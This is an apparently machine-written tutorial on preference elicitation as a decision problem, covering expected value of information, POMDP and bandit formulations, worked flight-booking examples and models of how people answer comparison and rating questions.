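# Preference elicitation as a decision problem: POMDPs, bandit algorithms and when to ask a person

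## What it means to treat asking as a decision

Preference elicitation is the process of finding out what a person wants so that someone else, or a piece of software, can choose well on their behalf. Shopping websites do it, and so do doctors before they recommend a test. People find questions about their own preferences tiring and hard to answer consistently, and a good choice rarely requires asking about everything that might matter. So before choosing for the person, the system has to decide which questions, if any, are worth asking. Researchers mostly model this decision as either a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) or a multi-armed bandit.

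*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells a software agent to book a flight to London. The paper uses this request to show how much an ordinary instruction leaves out: the budget, the preferred departure time and the tolerance for layovers. Suppose the agent has narrowed the search to a direct flight and a cheaper one with a layover. It can book its best guess now and risk buying the wrong ticket, or it can first ask the traveller a question (a query), which takes some of the traveller's time and patience but gives the agent a better idea of what they like.

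An agent does badly if it follows a fixed rule about asking. If it never asks, it will sometimes buy the wrong ticket, and if it always asks, it can do even worse. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents that serve the same user over many tasks, and the agent that asked about every unknown preference had lower net utility than one that asked nothing. The paper's measure of net utility subtracts for the user's effort and for the personal information that an answer reveals.

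### Utilities, beliefs and one answer

To compare booking with asking, the agent needs both on one scale. A utility function supplies it: a number for each outcome that says how much the person values it, here between 0 and 1. The agent cannot see this function. Say it considers two possibilities, a traveller who mainly wants to save time and one who mainly wants to save money, with these made-up utilities:

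| Traveller | Direct flight | Flight with layover |
|---|---|---|
| Saves time | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Saves money | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The agent's belief is its probability distribution over these possible utility functions. Past bookings might suggest 0.6 for the time-saver and 0.4 for the money-saver. The expected utility of a booking is then the average of its utilities, weighted by the belief. For the direct flight that is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, and for the layover 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the agent must act now, it should book the direct flight. (Where a booking can turn out in several ways, because flights run late, the agent averages over those outcomes too.)

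This averaging treats 0.9 on the time-saver's scale as worth the same as 0.9 on the money-saver's, but nothing in the definition of a utility function guarantees that. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, acknowledges this problem in a footnote and advises uneasy readers to think of the numbers as expected money. Most later work also assumes that different people's utilities can be compared.

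Now let the agent ask, "Would you accept a layover to save $150?" People misread questions and answer carelessly, so an answer is evidence and not proof. Suppose a money-saver says yes with probability 0.9 and a time-saver with probability 0.2. These probabilities form the response model. Bayes' rule turns them into a new belief: multiply the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gives to the answer, then rescale so that the results sum to one. After a yes,

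$$P(\text{saves money} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.36}{0.48} = 0.75.$$

With that belief, the layover has an expected utility of 0.70 and the direct flight 0.60, so the agent switches. After a no, the probability that the person is a money-saver drops to about 0.08, and the agent stays with the direct flight, which now has an expected utility of about 0.87.

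Before asking, the agent does not know the answer, but it can calculate a probability of 0.48 for yes and 0.52 for no. Averaged over these two answers, booking after asking has an expected utility of about 0.79, compared with 0.74 for booking at once. The gain of roughly 0.05 is the question's expected value of information (EVOI). If being asked reduces the traveller's utility by 0.03, the agent should ask. If it reduces it by 0.10, the agent should book the direct flight without asking and accept that this will be wrong for some people.

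The question has value only because one of its answers would change the booking. If the agent would book the direct flight whatever the reply, asking would have no value, however much it taught the agent about the traveller. The value of a question also grows with the stakes. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a correct guess in an animal guessing game earns 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earns 10, so an agent equally unsure in both should be willing to ask more questions before making the diagnosis. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% sure" accounts for the agent's uncertainty but not for the stakes.

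### The hidden state

One question may lead to another, so the agent needs a way to describe a whole sequence of choices. The standard way is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state of the world and collects a reward, and the world then moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A good policy yields a lot of reward over the whole run, which can mean accepting less early on.

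In an MDP the agent can see the state, but in a POMDP it sees only observations whose probabilities depend on the state. It therefore acts on its belief about the state, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every observation, and its policy gives an action for each belief. Some actions can then be worth taking only because they reduce its uncertainty about the state.

Elicitation fits this framework closely. In Boutilier's version, the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays fixed throughout the process. Each query carries a penalty and produces an answer, which serves as an observation. Decisions, such as booking the flight, end the process and bring a reward that depends on the utility function. Asking and deciding are both ordinary actions, so the agent needs no separate rule for when to stop asking. It stops when a decision has a higher value than any further query.

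Writing a problem in this form is much easier than solving it. There are infinitely many possible beliefs even with only two kinds of traveller, and computing the best action for each belief is usually infeasible, so people approximate.

### The row of slot machines

The multi-armed bandit takes its name from a gambler in front of a row of slot machines, each an "arm" with its own unknown average payout. Each round, the gambler pulls one arm and sees what it pays. Pulling an arm does not change any of the machines. The gambler wants the largest total payout over all the rounds.

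The difficulty is that the arm with the best record so far may not be the best arm. Exploitation means pulling the arm that looks best now, and exploration means trying another one in order to learn about it. Too much of the first can leave the gambler stuck on a mediocre machine, and too much of the second wastes rounds on bad ones. Regret measures how well a rule handles this: it is the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. Over $T$ rounds, with $\mu^*$ the average payout of the best arm and $r_t$ the reward in round $t$,

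$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

If one machine pays 0.6 on average and the other 0.5, a gambler who spends 30 of 100 pulls on the worse one has an expected regret of 3. The gambler can't calculate this while playing, because it requires knowing which machine is better. Researchers use regret to compare rules for choosing between machines, and they have found rules whose regret per pull shrinks towards zero.

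It is tempting to treat the London agent as a gambler, with flights for arms. The trouble is what the agent gets to see. A gambler sees the payout of every pull. A booking agent buys the ticket, the traveller flies, and the utility of the trip stays in the traveller's head. **A standard bandit algorithm learns from the reward of each action it takes; an elicitor often never sees the reward and learns only from what the person says.**

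*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) formally models this gap as a "hidden utility bandit". In its simplest example, the agent pulls the first arm and gets an apple, whose utility to the person is 8. It pulls the second and gets a banana, worth 2. These utilities count towards the agent's score, but it observes only the fruit. It could pull both arms a thousand times and learn precisely how often each gives apples, without learning whether apples are any good. So on the third step it gives up a pull to ask a teacher (the paper's term for a person who answers queries) which fruit is better. The teacher says apples, and the agent pulls the first arm from then on.

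If each arm yields only its own fruit, the apple adds no regret, the banana adds 6, and the question adds the 8 that another apple would have brought, plus whatever the teacher charges. The total regret for those three steps is at least 14, which is worth incurring only if enough rounds remain.

Each pull of a slot machine gives the gambler both a reward and information about that machine. In preference elicitation, asking a question gives the system information but no reward, while acting produces a reward that the system doesn't observe. A bandit algorithm therefore can't run on an elicitation problem until someone supplies a substitute for the unobserved reward, usually the person's answers.

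The distinction is not always sharp. A traveller may cancel the ticket or leave a rating, and a system that gets many such signals is closer to the gambler's position. The two frameworks can also be combined. Freedman and colleagues start from a bandit, hide the rewards, add teachers, and then convert the result to a POMDP to solve it.

The frameworks also tend to differ in how many decisions an answer serves. Boutilier's process ends with one decision, whereas a bandit runs for many rounds. The number of decisions can determine whether to ask at all. In an example from Wang and colleagues, asking about a seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer improves each later task that uses it by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking loses 0.10 by asking, so it never asks. Over four bookings, the same answer brings 0.20, which is more than the penalty. Both calculations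 are correct, so the designer has to choose how many future tasks the agent should consider.

### From interviews to algorithms

Decision analysts measured utilities by interview long before computers were used to do it. Their classic tool is the standard gamble, which *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) traces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 book on game theory. The interviewer assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then offers a choice between an intermediate outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The utility of the intermediate outcome is the value of $p$ at which the person is indifferent between the two options. In medicine, the interviewer might ask whether a patient would take a pill that cures their condition with probability $p$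 and otherwise kills them painlessly.

Finding that point takes a series of questions for every outcome, and interviews soon grow too long. Chajewska and colleagues report that clinicians often gave up and used one "universal" utility function for all patients, which led to recommending prenatal testing to all women over 35. But in the researchers' model of that decision, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

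They proposed measuring only enough of a person's utility function to make a good decision. Their program starts from a belief learned from other people's utility functions, asks the question with the highest immediate value, updates its belief, and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation falls below a threshold. Successive questions can concern different outcomes, so the program doesn't need to determine the exact utility of any of them.

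They tried this on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women, in a model with 108 possible outcomes. With the looser of two thresholds, the program asked between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. With the stricter one, it asked between 5.9 and 9.0. The average loss in utility was at most 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, but one recommendation under the looser threshold lost 0.28. The stricter threshold cut the worst loss to 0.087. These results are good evidence that a few well-chosen questions can replace a long interview, but they come from a small set of recorded utilities, and a live patient might answer less consistently.

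Two years later, Boutilier objected to choosing each question as if it were the last, which the literature calls a myopic rule. Sometimes no single answer can change the decision, although two or three together would. A myopic program then assigns no value to any first question and asks nothing. The POMDP includes in a question's value the value of the later questions it makes possible. It also has a practical advantage, because most of the computation can happen before the user arrives. Boutilier's own implementation was preliminary. It generally asked few questions, but he reports that it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, which he attributed to crude approximations.

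Machine learning researchers came to preference elicitation because they wanted to train systems towards goals that nobody could write down properly. They had people compare pairs of outputs and estimated a reward function from the comparisons. This is reward learning, and its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now a routine part of training large language models. Traditional reward learning gathers feedback on a fixed schedule, so the system never decides whether a question is worth asking. Some later work lets the system decide. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a robot keeps a belief over reward functions and asks a person to compare two actions only when the computed value of the question passes a threshold.

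The older formulation is still in use. *YIELD* (2026) treats an interview conducted by a language model as a POMDP with a limited number of turns, in which the respondent's private information is the hidden state. Dong and colleagues' agent uses a language model to estimate the belief and the likely answers, then compares the value of each candidate question with its cost. It looks one question ahead, as Chajewska and colleagues' program did in 2000.

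## Writing the asking problem as a POMDP

A one-step rule ignores later questions. The system needs a model of the whole conversation to account for them, and Boutilier built his POMDP to provide one.

### The six parts

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), a standard reference, defines a POMDP by six parts. Boutilier specifies them for preference elicitation as follows.

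| Part | In general | In preference elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| States | The ways the world might be | The possible utility functions $u$ |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Queries $q$ and decisions $d$ |
| Transitions | How actions change the state | A query leaves $u$ as it was; a decision ends the process |
| Observations | What the agent can see | The user's answers $r$ |
| Observation function | The probability of each observation | The response model, $\Pr(r \mid q, u)$ |
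| Reward | What each action brings in each state | $-c(q)$ for a query; the expected utility of $d$ for a decision |

With $n$ possible outcomes, $u$ is a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers never change, unlike a robot's location, which is the hidden state in a typical navigation problem. Earlier answers therefore stay as informative as when the system received them. The order of the answers doesn't matter, provided each one depends only on the question and on $u$.

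Real users often work out what they want while talking about it. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) handles this by splitting the hidden state into the user's task, which never changes, and an "intent state", which tracks how much of that goal the user has revealed or refined so far. In one of its shopping examples, the user starts with "I need something to keep him busy", while the fixed task is to buy a particular toy excavator.

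Queries are one of the model's two kinds of action. Boutilier concentrates on standard gambles, in which the system can ask about any outcome $s_i$ and set the gamble's probability of the best outcome, $l$, to any value. Each pair of outcome and probability is a different query. He adds that any interaction that provides evidence about the utility function can count as a query, even if it isn't a literal question.

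A decision leads to outcome $s$ with a known probability $\Pr_d(s)$, and its reward is

$$EU(d,u) = \sum_s \Pr\nolimits_d(s)\,u(s).$$

The cost $c(q)$ covers whatever makes the question unwelcome, such as the time or mental effort it takes to answer. Boutilier gives each question a constant cost, though he concedes that it could reasonably depend on the user. Dong and colleagues define the cost over the whole dialogue, which would allow the tenth question to have a higher cost than the first, but their agent uses the same cost for every question.

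### The value of a belief

The system can base its actions on its belief $b$ instead of the full list of questions and answers, which keeps growing. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once the system has computed $b$ correctly, the history contains no further information about the state. The system can therefore treat $b$, which it observes perfectly, as the state of an ordinary MDP.

The value of a belief, $V^*(b)$, is the total reward that the system can expect from that point on if it makes the best choice at every step. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each belief through the values of the beliefs that might follow it:

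$$V^*(b) = \max\left\{\max_d EU(d,b),\;\; \max_q\left[-c(q) + \gamma \sum_r \Pr(r \mid q,b)\,V^*(b_{q,r})\right]\right\}.$$

The first option is to decide now. The expected utility of decision $d$, written $EU(d,b)$, is its utility averaged over the belief $b$. The London agent used the same calculation to get 0.74 for the direct flight.

The second option is to ask a question $q$, which reduces the reward by $c(q)$. The system computes the probability of each answer $r$, $\Pr(r \mid q,b)$, by averaging the response model over its belief $b$. After receiving $r$, it updates its belief to $b_{q,r}$ by Bayes' rule. The sum weights the value of each new belief by the probability of reaching it.

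The $V^*$ on the right-hand side is the value of holding the new belief with every option still open, including asking another question. If we replace it with the value of deciding immediately, $\max_d EU(d, b_{q,r})$, and set $\gamma$ to 1, the equation reduces to the one-step rule of asking only if the question's EVOI exceeds its cost.

(Readers who go back to Boutilier's paper will find the cost printed with a plus sign, although the costs in his examples are positive numbers. A positive cost has to be subtracted, as it is above.)

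The remaining symbol, $\gamma$, is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards for each step of delay. Kaelbling and colleagues note that discounting is equivalent to a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the process ends at each step. For a booking site, this could represent the chance that a customer closes the page. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a decision worth 0.90 now is worth only 0.855 after one more question, even if $c(q) = 0$. A designer who has already included the user's time in $c(q)$ should avoid counting it again through $\gamma$. If $c(q)$ is positive for every query, the model works without discounting, because the penalties for asking forever would add up to more than the reward from any decision.

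In this construction, the system's reward depends on its belief about the user. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the system still can't profit from merely thinking it knows the user well, because a correctly computed belief gives the true probabilities, so the reward is the true expected reward. This depends on the prior and the response model being right. If the response model treats people as more reliable than they are, the system will become confident too soon and overestimate how well its decisions serve them.

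### An example with three tickets

Suppose a travel agent's software can book a morning flight (A), an evening flight (B) or a flexible ticket (C). Half the customers value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. Everyone values the flexible ticket at 0.6. The software can ask "A or B?" as often as it likes. Each answer is correct with probability 0.9, independently of earlier answers, and each question reduces the total reward by 0.05. There is no discounting.

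With no information, A and B each have an expected utility of 0.5, so the best immediate booking is C, worth 0.6. If the software asks one question and the customer says A, the probability that they are an A type becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

An answer of B works the same way. After either answer, the software can book the named flight for an expected utility of 0.9, or 0.85 after subtracting 0.05 for asking. Asking once is clearly better than booking C without asking.

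Should it ask again? Say that the first answer was A. The second answer will also be A with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, which raises the probability of an A type to $0.81/0.82 \approx 0.988$. With probability 0.18 the second answer will be B. The two answers then cancel out, the belief returns to 0.5, and the best booking is C again. If the software has to book after this question, asking is worth

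$$0.82 \times \frac{0.81}{0.82} + 0.18 \times 0.6 - 0.05 = 0.868.$$

Stopping after the first answer is worth 0.9 (the penalty for the first question applies to both options), so a one-step rule stops.

This calculation goes wrong in the case where the answers disagree. It assumes that the software will then settle for the flexible ticket at 0.6. But the software would be back where it started, and from there it can get at least 0.85 by asking again. Using 0.85 in place of 0.6 gives

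$$0.81 + 0.18 \times 0.85 - 0.05 = 0.913,$$

which is more than 0.9, so the second question is worth asking after all.

To find the best policy exactly, notice that each A answer multiplies the odds of an A type by 9 and each B answer divides them by 9. The belief therefore depends only on how far one answer is ahead of the other. Let $V_0$ be the value when the answers are level and $V_1$ the value when one leads by one. Suppose that the software books as soon as one answer leads by two. Then

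$$V_0 = -0.05 + V_1,$$

$$V_1 = -0.05 + 0.82 \times \frac{0.81}{0.82} + 0.18\,V_0 = 0.76 + 0.18\,V_0.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $V_0 = 0.71 + 0.18\,V_0$, so

$$V_0 = \frac{0.71}{0.82} \approx 0.866, \qquad V_1 \approx 0.916.$$

It remains to check that stopping at a lead of two is right. At that point the booking has an expected utility of 0.988. Even a perfect answer could raise this by only 0.012, and a question costs 0.05. The full comparison looks like this:

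| Lead | Probability of the leading type | Value of booking now | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.916 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.940 |

The optimal policy is therefore to ask until one flight leads by two answers, then book it. The flights start level, so the software always asks at least two questions. With probability 0.82 the two answers agree and the software stops asking. Otherwise the flights are level again and it starts over, so the average number of questions $N$ satisfies $N = 2 + 0.18N$, which gives $N = 2/0.82 \approx 2.44$. As a check, $0.988 - 2.44 \times 0.05 \approx 0.866$, which matches the earlier value.

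The optimal policy gets 0.866, slightly better than the 0.85 from asking once. It cuts the chance of booking the wrong flight from 10% to 1.2%, but the penalty for the extra questions cancels most of that benefit. The improvement also depends on reacting to the answers, since software that always asked exactly two questions and then booked would get 0.818, which is worse than asking one. The one-step rule went wrong by expecting to fall back on the flexible ticket, which the optimal policy never books.

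Kaelbling and colleagues found the same kind of policy in a problem unrelated to preferences. An agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. If the odds start even, the agent's best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the required lead increases to five.

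The weak point of the booking example is its assumption that the customer's errors are independent. A customer who misread the question the first time may well misread it again. In the extreme case, a customer who is wrong once gives the same wrong answer every time, so the second answer always agrees with the first and adds no information. The policy still incurs the penalty for two questions and books the right flight 90% of the time, so it is worth 0.80 instead of 0.866, and asking once would have been better. Rewording the second question might help, but only if it makes the two errors less dependent on each other.

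### Stopping, noisy answers and different starting points

The maximum in the Bellman equation also determines when to stop asking, so the confidence at which the system stops depends on the costs and utilities. In the booking example, the software keeps asking at 90% confidence if a question costs 0.05, but stops there if it costs 0.07. Asking for a second answer is worthwhile only if the cost is below about 0.061, and above 0.30 the best choice is to book the flexible ticket without asking anything. Under the one-step rule, the software would ask for a second answer only if the cost were below 0.018.

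A designer who uses a confidence threshold has to tune it for each task and cost. In a test that combined the animal guessing game with medical diagnosis, at a cost of 0.01 per question, Dong and colleagues' agent scored 14.14, while the best threshold they tried scored 11.49. Across all their tasks and costs, the agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It looked only one question ahead, so these results support weighing the value of an answer against its cost, but they don't test whether planning further ahead helps.

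When language models choose when to stop asking questions, they seem to do so for other reasons. Dai and colleagues gave 14 models vague requests and let them talk to a simulated user before committing to a task. The researchers then checked whether each model ranked the user's real task first among 15 candidates. On average, the models did so in 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional work cases and 32% of coding cases. People in the same setting did so in 48% of cases.

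How long each model kept talking hardly depended on the kind of task. GPT-5.4 averaged between 1.2 and 2.4 turns in all three settings, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B between 6.4 and 8.5. The researchers built all three settings by the same recipe, so a good policy might also have needed a similar number of turns in each. But it is hard to see how both of these models could be close to optimal. The study's reward formula subtracts 0.02 for each turn and adds about 0.107 for each place that the true task moves up the ranking, so a single place pays for five turns. By that measure, committing after one or two turns is usually too early unless the model already knows the task or can't learn anything by asking. Longer conversations weren't enough either: Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest reward of all the models on shopping. (The researchers ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting,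 which may have hurt their results.)

The POMDP also handles wrong answers. A program that treats every answer as fact rules out all utility functions inconsistent with that answer, so if the customer says A and then B, it rules out both types and has none left. With a response model, the same two answers return the belief to 0.5. Boutilier's model gives each type of query a fixed probability of a false yes and a false no, which is one of several ways to model people's mistakes.

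Solving the equation gives an action for every belief, not only for those reachable from one starting point. Suppose the agency's records suggest that a returning customer is an A type with probability 0.9. The software can start as if it had already received one A answer, and ask. For a customer at 0.96, it should book the morning flight without asking, since even a perfect answer could add no more than 0.04. The same policy covers both customers, which Boutilier counts as an advantage over methods that plan for one fixed prior.

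### One decision or many

Boutilier's process ends after one decision, so anything the booking might reveal about the customer comes too late to use, and only queries provide useful information. This model suits a single purchase or medical recommendation. But a household robot or coding assistant makes thousands of choices for the same person, and each can be useful in itself while also revealing something about that person's preferences.

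The difference appears even when the customer in the example books ten identical trips and the software gets no feedback on any of them. Each answer now improves ten bookings, which is equivalent to dividing the cost of a question by ten. At 0.005 per question, the best policy is to ask until one answer leads by three, which takes 3.74 questions on average, all before the first booking.

If the system's actions also change its surroundings, the state needs a second part. Ko, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Structured Parameter Elicitation*, use the example of a planetary rover that knows where the rocks are but not which ones have scientific value. The rover can see its own position, $x$, which changes as it drives. The value of the rocks stays hidden and fixed, like a utility function. Writing $u$ for the hidden part, the state is the pair $(x,u)$, and the Bellman equation becomes

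$$V^*(x,b) = \max_a\left[R(x,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{x',o} \Pr(x',o \mid x,a,b)\,V^*(x',b')\right].$$

Here $R(x,a,b)$ is the immediate reward of action $a$ averaged over the belief, $o$ is what the system observes, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the new position and belief. The equation now treats asking and deciding together. Every action has an immediate reward, which may be negative, and may also produce information. The system can act for a while and then ask a question when a new situation makes one worthwhile, so there is no single moment when it stops asking.

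The person can also do more than answer questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a human and a robot who act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot can learn from what the human does, and the human can choose actions partly to teach the robot. The paper shows that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP. Solving it takes a lot of computation, however, because the solver has to plan for the human as well. At each step it chooses a rule that tells the human what to do under every possible reward function. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the number of such rules as $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}$, where $|\mathcal{A}^H|$ is the number of actions open to the human and $|\Theta|$ is the number of reward functions.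 With only five actions and ten reward functions, there are almost 10 million rules to choose from at every step.

These models keep the human's preferences fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes this assumption in a game with many rounds, each with its own reward. The human's preferences may change between rounds, as long as the whole sequence is set before play begins. The paper also proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences can adapt to what has happened in the game. Learning is therefore harder for an assistant that influences what its user wants than for one whose user's preferences change independently of its actions.

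### Why real cases are hard

The ticket example was easy because a single number described the belief, and only a few of its values mattered. Some researchers simplify real problems in the same way. *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (2012), on software that suggests toolbar changes to its users, proposes measuring people's utility functions in advance and grouping them into a few types. The POMDP then only has to infer which type a new user belongs to. If a user fits none of the types, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among them, and can assign nearly all of it to a type that describes the user badly.

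Without such types, the belief is a probability density over all lists of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1. Boutilier notes that expected utility is linear in $u$, so the system needs only each outcome's average utility to find the best immediate decision. But to choose questions, it also has to track how people differ and how their utilities for different outcomes are correlated. If a second group of customers all valued both A and B at exactly 0.5, their average utilities would be the same as in the example, and the best immediate booking would still be C. Asking "A or B?" would be no use with this group, although it helps a good deal with the first.

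The system's belief gets harder to track with every answer. Suppose it starts as a simple bell curve over the utility of one outcome, and the system asks whether this utility is at least 0.5. A yes reduces the weight of everything below 0.5 but doesn't remove it, because the answer might be wrong. The belief now consists of two pieces of a bell curve with a jump between them. In Boutilier's scheme, $t$ questions can produce up to $2^t$ pieces, so twenty questions about twenty different outcomes could produce more than a million. A program can drop the pieces with the least weight or fit a simpler curve to the whole, but then its belief is only approximate.

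Finding the best action for each belief is a separate difficulty. With finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, each complete plan ("listen, and if the sound comes from the left, open the right door") has an expected value that is linear in the belief, and the value function is the highest of these lines at each point. In the tiger problem, there are 27 possible plans for two steps, and Kaelbling and colleagues show that only five are needed. If the useless plans were kept, the count would rise to 2,187 for three steps and more than 14 million for four. In Boutilier's problem, the value function has no convenient closed form, and at every belief the system has to search over a continuous range of gamble probabilities $l$ to find the best query. He couldn't use standard solvers for finite problems, so he turned to approximations.

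Rounding the utilities to a few levels makes the problem finite again, but still large. Ko and colleagues consider a telephone booking system with ten preferences, such as airline and seat, each with ten possible values. A general belief must assign a probability to each of the $10^{10}$ combinations. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), the assistant's user could have any of roughly $10^{400}$ goals, too many for any computer to list, let alone update a probability for each.

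Structure makes some of these problems manageable. If the ten preferences were independent, the booking system could store ten short lists with ten probabilities each, 100 numbers in total. Ko and colleagues also allow some preferences to depend on each other in groups, and prove that the belief keeps its compact form as long as each answer concerns preferences within a single group. "Which airline do you prefer?" meets this condition, but the answer to "Would you give up your favourite airline for an aisle seat?" links airline and seat, so it meets the condition only if the two are already in the same group. This is a problem for elicitation because questions about trade-offs are often the ones that settle a decision.

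Systems built on language models tend to give up the exact belief. *YIELD* replaces it with the model's internal representation of the conversation, which is always available but may not hold everything relevant that the respondent has said. Dong and colleagues' agent keeps explicit probabilities, but it gets them by showing the language model each imagined answer and asking for a new estimate, not by applying Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the possible new beliefs always average out to the current one, so, setting aside the burden of asking, an answer can never lower the expected value of the decision. The language model's estimates may not average out this way, so the agent may calculate that a harmless question would make the decision worse, or that an uninformative one is worth asking.

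## Modelling how people answer

The response model in the ticket example was a single number, a 90% chance that a customer answers correctly, chosen only for convenience. Real people make more mistakes on some questions than on others, and a system that models those mistakes wrongly will misinterpret their answers. How to model the mistakes depends first on what the system asks.

### Gambles, comparisons and ratings

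In a standard gamble, a person chooses between outcome $s_i$ for certain and a gamble with probability $l$ of the best outcome. Someone who never made mistakes would say yes to the certain outcome whenever $u(s_i)$ was at least $l$. Boutilier assumes fixed probabilities of a false yes (a yes when $u(s_i)$ is below $l$) and a false no, and sets both to 0.03 in his experiments.

Gambles have the advantage that the best and worst outcomes fix the two ends of the scale, so each answer gives information about how good $s_i$ is in absolute terms. The fixed error rates are less convincing. They imply that a patient whose utility is 0.51 answers a question about $l = 0.50$ as reliably as one whose utility is 0.99, when the first patient would answer almost at random. A system that relied on this could determine a utility to two decimal places in about ten questions, but real answers are unlikely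 to support that precision.

Comparisons are easier to answer. The system shows two options and asks which is better, as the website LM Arena does when it has users judge the responses of two language models. The usual response model is the Boltzmann formula. If $\Delta = u(i) - u(j)$ is the utility gap between the options, the person picks $i$ with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\beta u(i)}}{e^{\beta u(i)} + e^{\beta u(j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}.$$

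The rationality parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the option they value more. With $\beta = 1$ the formula is the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, and the person picks the better option 73% of the time when the two values differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. With $\beta = 0$ they are equally likely to pick either option.

In the ticket example, the morning and evening flights differ by 1 and customers choose correctly 90% of the time, which corresponds to $\beta = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If the software asked an A type to choose between the morning flight and the flexible ticket, which differ by only 0.4, the formula would predict a correct answer 71% of the time. Freedman and colleagues suggest that much of the formula's success in practice comes from predicting more mistakes when the options are closer in value.

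The formula cannot represent some preferences that people have, such as cycles, which no list of utilities can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different attribute dominates each comparison.

A system can also ask for a rating, such as a score from 0 to 10 for each flight. The simplest response model treats the score as the true utility plus a random error. Ratings measure the size of a preference directly, and twenty flights need only twenty ratings, whereas comparing every pair would take 190 questions. But one person's 7 may be another's 9, and the same person may grow stricter over a long session. A comparison avoids much of this because the person judges both options at the same moment and by the same standard.

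Ratings can also be used to learn rankings. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error of predicted scores also lowers an upper bound on how often the predictions put a pair in the wrong order. This result is about fitting scores, so it doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons lead to better decisions for the same effort from the person answering.

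### What mistakes reveal

Comparisons seem to say only which option is better. But if people make more mistakes on closer calls, the frequency of their mistakes also says how close the call was. Solving the Boltzmann formula for the gap gives

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks the morning flight in 80% of repeated comparisons, the gap is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Freedman and colleagues' simplest algorithm estimates the gap this way, by counting how often a teacher prefers each item and putting the fraction into the formula.

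Their example of a system that recommends conferences to a student shows why the size of a gap can matter. Benchmark papers are worth 5 to the student and theory papers 1. At one conference, 80% of papers are about applications and 20% are theory; at another, 20% are about applications and 80% are benchmarks. If application papers are worth 8, the first conference is better, by 6.6 to 5.6. If they are worth 6, the second is better, by 5.2 to 5.0. The student ranks the three kinds of paper the same way in both cases, so a professor who never makes mistakes gives the same answers in both. A professor with $\beta = 1$ would wrongly pick benchmarks over applications 5% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, so the system could eventually tell the two cases apart.

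How much does one answer reveal about the gap? The standard measure is Fisher information, which Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, use to choose whom to ask. It is the average square of the slope of the log-probability of the answer, here with respect to $\Delta$. If the person picks $i$, the log-probability is $\ln p$ and its slope is $\beta(1-p)$. If they pick $j$, it is $\ln(1-p)$, with slope $-\beta p$. Weighting the two squares by their probabilities gives

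$$I = p\,\beta^2(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,\beta^2p^2 = \beta^2p(1-p).$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, $p$ approaches one half and the information shrinks like $\beta^2/4$. As $\beta$ grows, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $\beta^2$ increases, so the information vanishes again unless the gap is exactly zero. After $n$ independent answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. For a gap of 1:

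| β | Picks the better option | Information per answer | Answers for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 600 |
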